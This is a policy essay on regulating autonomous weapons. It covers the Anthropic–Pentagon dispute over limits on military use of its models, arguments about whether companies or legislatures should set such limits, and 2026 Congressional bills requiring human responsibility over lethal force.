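Campaigners against mines could hold up a mine at a press conference and introduce people who had lost legs to mines. Survivors of a drone attack, by contrast, may not know whether the drone was autonomous. Mines and bomblets also go on killing after a war, when there is no military advantage left to weigh against the harm. Most autonomous weapons would not do this. A machine built to shoot people would be easier to stigmatise than a munition that homes in on radar, which is a practical argument for starting with the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

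Armies may also find autonomous weapons harder to give up than mines. In 1996 fifteen retired American officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the Gulf War, wrote that antipersonnel mines were "not essential", but the United States still did not join the ban. Few officers whose drones face jamming would say they could do without autonomy.

Dual-use parts were also a problem for the mine campaign. Vishay, which made electronic components, told Human Rights Watch that it often did not know who the final customer was or what its parts were for, and Motorola promised only that it would not knowingly supply mine makers. But every new batch of mines needs new chips, so a supplier that learns where its chips are going can still withhold them from later batches. Suppliers of execution drugs have more power, because each execution uses up a dose and the remaining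 stock expires. An army that has a copy of an AI model, however, can install it on any number of drones without going back to the developer.

Withdrawal from a treaty would also give other states less warning if the banned capability were software. Poland and Finland had destroyed their mines, so after leaving the Ottawa treaty they need factories, contracts and years of production to rebuild their stocks. A state that had removed an autonomous mode from its drones could keep the code and reinstall it on the day its withdrawal took effect. Its neighbours would have only the notice period, six months under the Ottawa treaty, in which to react. To provide the same warning as the mine ban, a treaty on autonomous weapons would need a longer notice period or limits on hardware that takes time to rebuild.

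## Who should set the limit: companies, governments or legislatures

In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon both accepted that autonomous weapons need some limits, but they disagreed about who may set them. Better definitions or inspections would not have settled that disagreement.

### Elected control and the private veto

An army kills in its country's name, so the people who decide how it kills should answer to that country's voters. Officers answer to a civilian secretary, and voters can remove the government that appointed him. But voters can't remove Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, if soldiers suffer because he wrongly withheld a weapon they needed.

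This is a strong argument against a company that wants to direct operations, but a weaker one against a company that declines to sell. Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from connecting a rival's model to a swarm. A refusal works as a veto only when the army can't replace the product in time. However, the Pentagon needed seven months to replace Claude, which is a long time in a war. The worry about reliable supply is therefore a good reason to make suppliers state their limits before the sale and keep them unchanged during operations, but not to forbid limits altogether.

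Elected control also means more than control by the defence secretary. The US Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, but it gives Congress the power to make rules for "the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". Hegseth's demand for any lawful use was a departmental order that Congress had not voted on.

The government's best argument is that other suppliers could claim the same right as Anthropic to restrict how the military uses their products. That argument would hold even if Anthropic were correct about autonomous weapons. A supplier with factories in China could forbid the use of its software to defend Taiwan, or an owner who admired a foreign ruler could bar attacks on that ruler's army. Many people who applauded Anthropic would be appalled. Such cases aren't far-fetched, since Musk refused to extend Starlink coverage near Crimea in 2022.

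The same reasoning applies to governments. A rule that suppliers must accept every lawful use would also bind them under the next administration, which may want to use autonomous weapons against protesters and may first change the law to allow it. It is not obvious which danger is larger. Having several suppliers makes an army less exposed to one owner's politics, and letting suppliers refuse some uses provides a small check on a government that abuses its power.

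### What a supplier is entitled to refuse

Anthropic was not conscripted, and a company whose staff don't want to help build a weapon can ordinarily leave the work to another supplier. American law gives soldiers less freedom to refuse. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a conscientious objector must oppose all war, not just a particular one. A supplier that sells an army most of its services but objects to one use is asking for more latitude than a drafted soldier gets, but unlike the soldier, it has a customer that can buy elsewhere.

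A supplier's freedom not to take part covers its own conduct, so it justifies refusing to train a model for targeting or to renew a contract. It is a weaker justification for controlling what an army does years later with a copy it has paid for and installed, unless the army agreed to that control when it signed the contract.

Suppliers also know their products' faults. American liability law gives them a reason to disclose those faults, but leaves approval of the design to the government. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off the Virginia coast and its co-pilot drowned. His father sued the manufacturer over an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier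 warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

A supplier that follows *Boyle* warns the military and lets it choose. This approach suits the helicopter escape hatch in that case better than a language model, because nobody can specify precisely how a model will respond to every radar reading. Amodei's doubts about reliability still count as a warning under this approach, but he needs a further reason to justify a prohibition.

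Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses and try to prevent abuses "directly linked" to their products through a business relationship. How much a company should do depends partly on its involvement and partly on its leverage, meaning its ability to change what the customer does.

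Suppose a supplier knows that its model confuses buses with missile launchers, and an army asks to connect it to the munitions over the valley. Under the principles, the supplier should investigate the risk before the sale and use its leverage, for instance by requiring tests or an operator who can abort an attack. If the army refuses and the supplier can't gain more leverage, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might do. A supplier whose model only summarises maintenance manuals bears much less responsibility.

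The principles aren't legally binding on companies, and they don't forbid selling weapons. Killing an enemy soldier in accordance with humanitarian law isn't normally a human rights abuse, so the principles support Anthropic's practice of attaching conditions more clearly than its particular ban. Under the principles, governments should also promote respect for human rights among the companies they do business with. Punishing a supplier for a condition meant to protect civilians is hard to reconcile with that recommendation.

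Companies can also argue that their limits fill a gap in the law. Employees of OpenAI and Google argued in a court brief supporting Anthropic that developers' own restrictions matter because no public law yet sets such limits. Neither American law nor any treaty prohibits autonomous weapons as a class. But this argument applies only until a legislature acts. If Congress debated autonomous weapons and chose to allow them, a supplier could still decline the work, but it could no longer claim to be filling a gap left by Congress.

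### Why neither side has public consent

Some scholars reject both the Pentagon's and its suppliers' claims to authority. Jessica Tillipman's complaint that procurement negotiations exclude the public applies to both. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues more generally that power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that those who use it have the authority to do so and use it properly. He was writing about computational systems generally, but the test fits this dispute well.

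A classified contract fails this test because citizens can't read it. A usage policy does better because the company publishes it, but the public never authorised the company to write it. The Pentagon's directive does best of the three because it is public and comes from officials with legal authority. However, officials can change it without a vote, and most citizens can't learn how they apply it to a particular weapon.

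A statute would meet Lazar's test more fully, but the people most at risk from an American autonomous weapon are usually foreigners who can't vote in American elections. Their own governments can represent them only in treaty negotiations, and some of those governments have no mandate from them either.

### What the polls measure

Opinion polls show that people dislike autonomous weapons, but provide much less evidence about who people think should restrict them. Around the end of 2020, the polling company Ipsos asked about 19,000 adults in 28 countries how they felt about using lethal autonomous weapons in war. Ipsos explained that such weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike drones whose targets people choose. Sixty-two per cent opposed their use, 21 per cent supported it and the rest were unsure. The campaign against such weapons commissioned the online survey.

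Public opposition to autonomous weapons can shift with the circumstances. In survey experiments published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more supportive of developing the weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them if that would protect American troops. A government that says its rivals are building autonomous weapons can therefore expect to gain some public support for building its own.

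A newer American poll comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter rules. Its *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* reports that 75 per cent wanted "meaningful human judgment" in wartime decisions to kill, not AI deciding alone. Hegseth could agree with that too, since his department's directive requires human judgment and he could deny that it leaves anything entirely to AI. None of these questions was about whether a company, the Pentagon or Congress should decide, so neither side of the Anthropic dispute can claim the answers as a mandate.

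### Kelly's provision

Congress could supply that mandate through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill it passes nearly every year. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), about the 2027 bill, Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that Vice President J.D. Vance had also called for keeping life-and-death decisions in human hands.

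On 4 June, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) as a stand-alone bill. It takes its definition of an autonomous weapon almost word for word from the Pentagon's directive. It would require the Pentagon to design and use such weapons and other military AI so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force.

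The bill defines this phrase as the ability to exercise informed human agency. A person must be able to understand the context in which the weapon operates, "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law. Humanitarian law already makes the commander responsible. As Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, said in WUWM's *Killer robots* (2026), "You cannot hold a machine accountable". Kelly's bill adds a duty to give the commander some means of meeting that responsibility.

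The bill's design rules cover supervision during the mission, a way to stop an attack, manual control if an enemy jams the weapon, enough information to understand the weapon's decisions, and records for reviewing an attack later. But the department has to meet them only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the first three apply only "when appropriate given system design". An engineer who leaves the radio out of a loitering munition can therefore argue that supervision, which the bill is supposed to require, isn't appropriate for that design.

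The certification rule is harder to avoid. Before the department fields a weapon that can select and engage targets without supervision, its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to certify that the weapon allows for ultimate human responsibility and works reliably. Independent testers would first try to jam, spoof and manipulate it. A significant software update or a new environment would require another test. The director would also have to publish testing standards within 18 months.

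The bill wouldn't prohibit autonomous weapons designed to intercept incoming threats if their design includes human supervision. This exemption is close to the written exception that could have settled the missile-defence argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but it doesn't cover unsupervised interceptors. Those would need certification, which a department planning its missile defences can seek years in advance.

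### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the sections on autonomy mostly follow a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but also include substantial parts of Kelly's bill. The committee's Republican majority accepted these sections.

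The combination explains why the draft both encourages and restricts military use of AI. Senator Chris Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) describes a policy of maximising AI and autonomy "to the fullest extent practicable" and a rule that operators must be able to monitor and manually deactivate any AI-enabled system in use. The committee likewise urges the Pentagon to make the most of these technologies but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and Kelly's ultimate human responsibility. It would also write the directive's review process into law and forbid the use of AI or autonomy to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

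According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the measure would essentially ban the use of lethal force by AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The headline overstates the measure, because the directive already uses those words and still permits autonomous weapons.

Turning a directive into a statute still matters because neither the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board nor a president can repeal an act of Congress. The board can, however, waive requirements that no statute imposes, and a president can order a new directive, as Trump did in June. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, write that the amendment would override Trump's order by blocking the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to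 striking it. That claim is too strong if a human decision before launch is enough to satisfy the law.

The testing office would be largely responsible for enforcement, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If the office had too few testers, its certificates might reassure Congress while providing little information.

### Rival bills

Other senators proposed firmer rules. Elissa Slotkin's bill of March 2026 would prohibit autonomous lethal force unless the defence secretary signs a waiver, a task he couldn't delegate, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). He would have to notify Congress within five days, though he could put the important details in a classified annex.

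Adam Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), also covers semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or rank targets. For every engagement or class of engagements, the department would have to name an accountable commander, defined as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon. This avoids blaming a junior operator, but that commander may never have seen the target.

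Under Schiff's rule on lost communications, a drone that loses its link must not attack individual targets, groups or "specific types of targets" that no operator had selected beforehand. The phrase "specific types of targets" could leave a loophole. A commander who entered one type of radar vehicle before launch could say that he had selected a type, and that the munition may keep searching for and attacking such vehicles. To prevent this, Schiff would have to require the operator to select an individual target or a particular group.

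The bill also ties weapons to the department's ethical principles for AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025". Congress can keep an older version of a standard in force by specifying a date, as OpenAI says its contract does.

The House version leaves most of the drafting to the Pentagon. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the department would have a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The policy would have to "preserve existing human command responsibility" and include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and terminates a use of force. The word "existing" suggests that the House doesn't intend a stricter standard than today's.

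| Rule | What it requires of people | Radar-hunting munition with no link | Who can set the rule aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive | Appropriate human judgment | Allowed after senior review | The deputy secretary can waive the review |
| House text | Identified people responsible for the use of force | Depends on the policy the Pentagon writes | Depends on that policy |
| Senate committee text | Appropriate judgment and ultimate responsibility | Depends on how far the design rules bend | Unclear |
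| Kelly's bill | Ability to understand, supervise or stop, and comply with the law | Possible if certified | Congress, since there is no waiver clause |
| Slotkin's bill | Human oversight of lethal force | Prohibited without a waiver | The secretary in person |
| Anthropic's limit | A human in the loop | Prohibited if Claude selects the target | Anthropic |

Anthropic's limit is stricter than most of these rules on the one point it covers, but it applies only to weapons that use Claude. Kelly's limit would apply to any supplier's model and to a vision model that the army trained itself.

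The bills could also affect existing contracts. OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where law or policy requires human *control*. Schiff's bill would trigger the clause because it requires the commander to exercise "judgment, and control", but the committee's language about judgment and responsibility might not trigger it.

### Waivers

Under the directive, the officials who review autonomous weapons can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review for an "urgent military need". Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress already requires a written notice within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The rule doesn't require a second notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected, and they suggest Congress should require one.

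The Senate committee's text doesn't mention the waiver. A court or a later secretary could conclude that a statute setting minimum standards rules it out, or that Congress adopted the review process with the waiver included. Since wars produce urgent needs, an express waiver with a short expiry date would be safer than leaving officials to guess. Basumallik and colleagues also suggest letting the whole provision expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revisit it. That keeps the law up to date, but it also gives opponents a regular chance to block its renewal.

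Both the Pentagon and Anthropic accepted that a limit might need exceptions. According to Michael, Anthropic would have required an officer to ask the company for one. Slotkin would have the officer ask the defense secretary, whom Congress can summon to explain the decision. Slotkin's arrangement is better for decisions about killing, provided that the secretary can answer in time.

### Civilians and the limits of the bills

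Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argue in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the measures before Congress leave important gaps in the protection of civilians. Such harm can occur even without an autonomous weapon. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that early in the Iran war, for example, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed old information in Maven, because the site had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest.

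If Baker is right, neither a ban on autonomous weapons nor human approval of the target based on the same outdated file would have prevented the attack. Kelly's bill does extend to AI that isn't part of an autonomous weapon. It would also create a central repository for failures and near misses, modelled on aviation safety reporting, and the committee kept that provision. Reports collected there might show that outdated databases cause more deaths than faulty target recognition, which would mean Congress had started by regulating the smaller danger.

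### The bill in November 2026

The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Senate committee had approved its own by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against that bill, although it contained his provision, because of its cost and the war with Iran. On 14 July a motion to begin debate in the full Senate failed. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, also cited Iran and the bill's funding. The rules on autonomous weapons were therefore stalled by disputes over unrelated issues.

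On 3 November Democrats won majorities in both chambers. By mid-November, staff of the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise that the outgoing Congress might still pass. If it doesn't, the bills expire on 3 January 2027 and the new Congress starts again. Reed, who co-wrote the bill that much of the Senate text is based on, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

Democrats who want stricter rules could wait for January, but they would have to pass a new bill, and the president could veto it. An annual defence bill is hard to veto because so much else depends on it, and in January 2021 Congress overrode Trump's veto of one. The present text also has the support of Republicans on the committee, which a tougher version might lose.

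### Companies that ask for public rules

Technology companies and their founders have repeatedly asked governments to act. In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk, warned the parties to the CCW of a third revolution in warfare and asked them to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". Their letter proposed no treaty text. The 2018 pledge that Demis Hassabis signed went further and called for strong international laws against lethal autonomous weapons. The robot makers who promised in 2022 not to arm their machines also asked policymakers to prohibit misuse.

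Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that the world could not leave the development of AI solely to private companies. He focused on helping governments test AI systems and did not propose a treaty on autonomous weapons. During the dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei told CBS News that such questions belong to Congress in the long run, but that it moves slowly.

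Companies that ask for rules are probably sincere, but they also stand to benefit. A law that binds every supplier would protect a careful firm from losing contracts to a less careful one, and the firm would no longer have to defend its own limit against the government. But asking for "rules" commits a company to little. It would help legislators more by endorsing particular wording, publishing the failure rates behind its concerns, and saying whether it would drop its own limit once the law took effect.

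### From a national law to a treaty

A country that has already restricted a weapon at home gives up less by joining a treaty. Belgium banned antipersonnel mines in 1995, two years before the Ottawa treaty, and cluster munitions in 2006, two years before the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It was also among the seven countries that proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons in November 2026. But Belgium may simply favour such bans, in which case its laws didn't cause its diplomacy.

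The American record on treaties banning weapons is less encouraging. The United States restricted mines and cluster munitions under its own policies without joining the treaty banning either. It took 14 years to join the protocol on blinding lasers, even though the protocol largely matched Pentagon policy. A treaty also needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all of them vote. Greenberg Traurig counted at least 55 Democrats and allied independents in the next Senate, so a treaty might need the votes of a dozen Republicans.

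A law based on "appropriate levels of human judgment" could make it easier for American diplomats to accept a treaty that uses the same phrase. It could equally give them a reason to refuse anything stronger, since they could say Congress had settled the matter.

The Trump administration has agreed to human control of military AI in principle, but not to a treaty requiring it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no specific military limits. Neither government explained whether a human must approve each attack or only the operation as a whole. That same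 week in Geneva, the United States was proposing non-binding guidelines.

Testing standards might help the negotiations more than a shared slogan. If Congress enacted Kelly's 18-month deadline in December 2026, the Pentagon would have to publish its standards by June 2028, when the Geneva experts are still scheduled to be working on their instrument. Other delegations could then debate error rates and test conditions, and ask the United States why it would not accept internationally the standards its own law already required.
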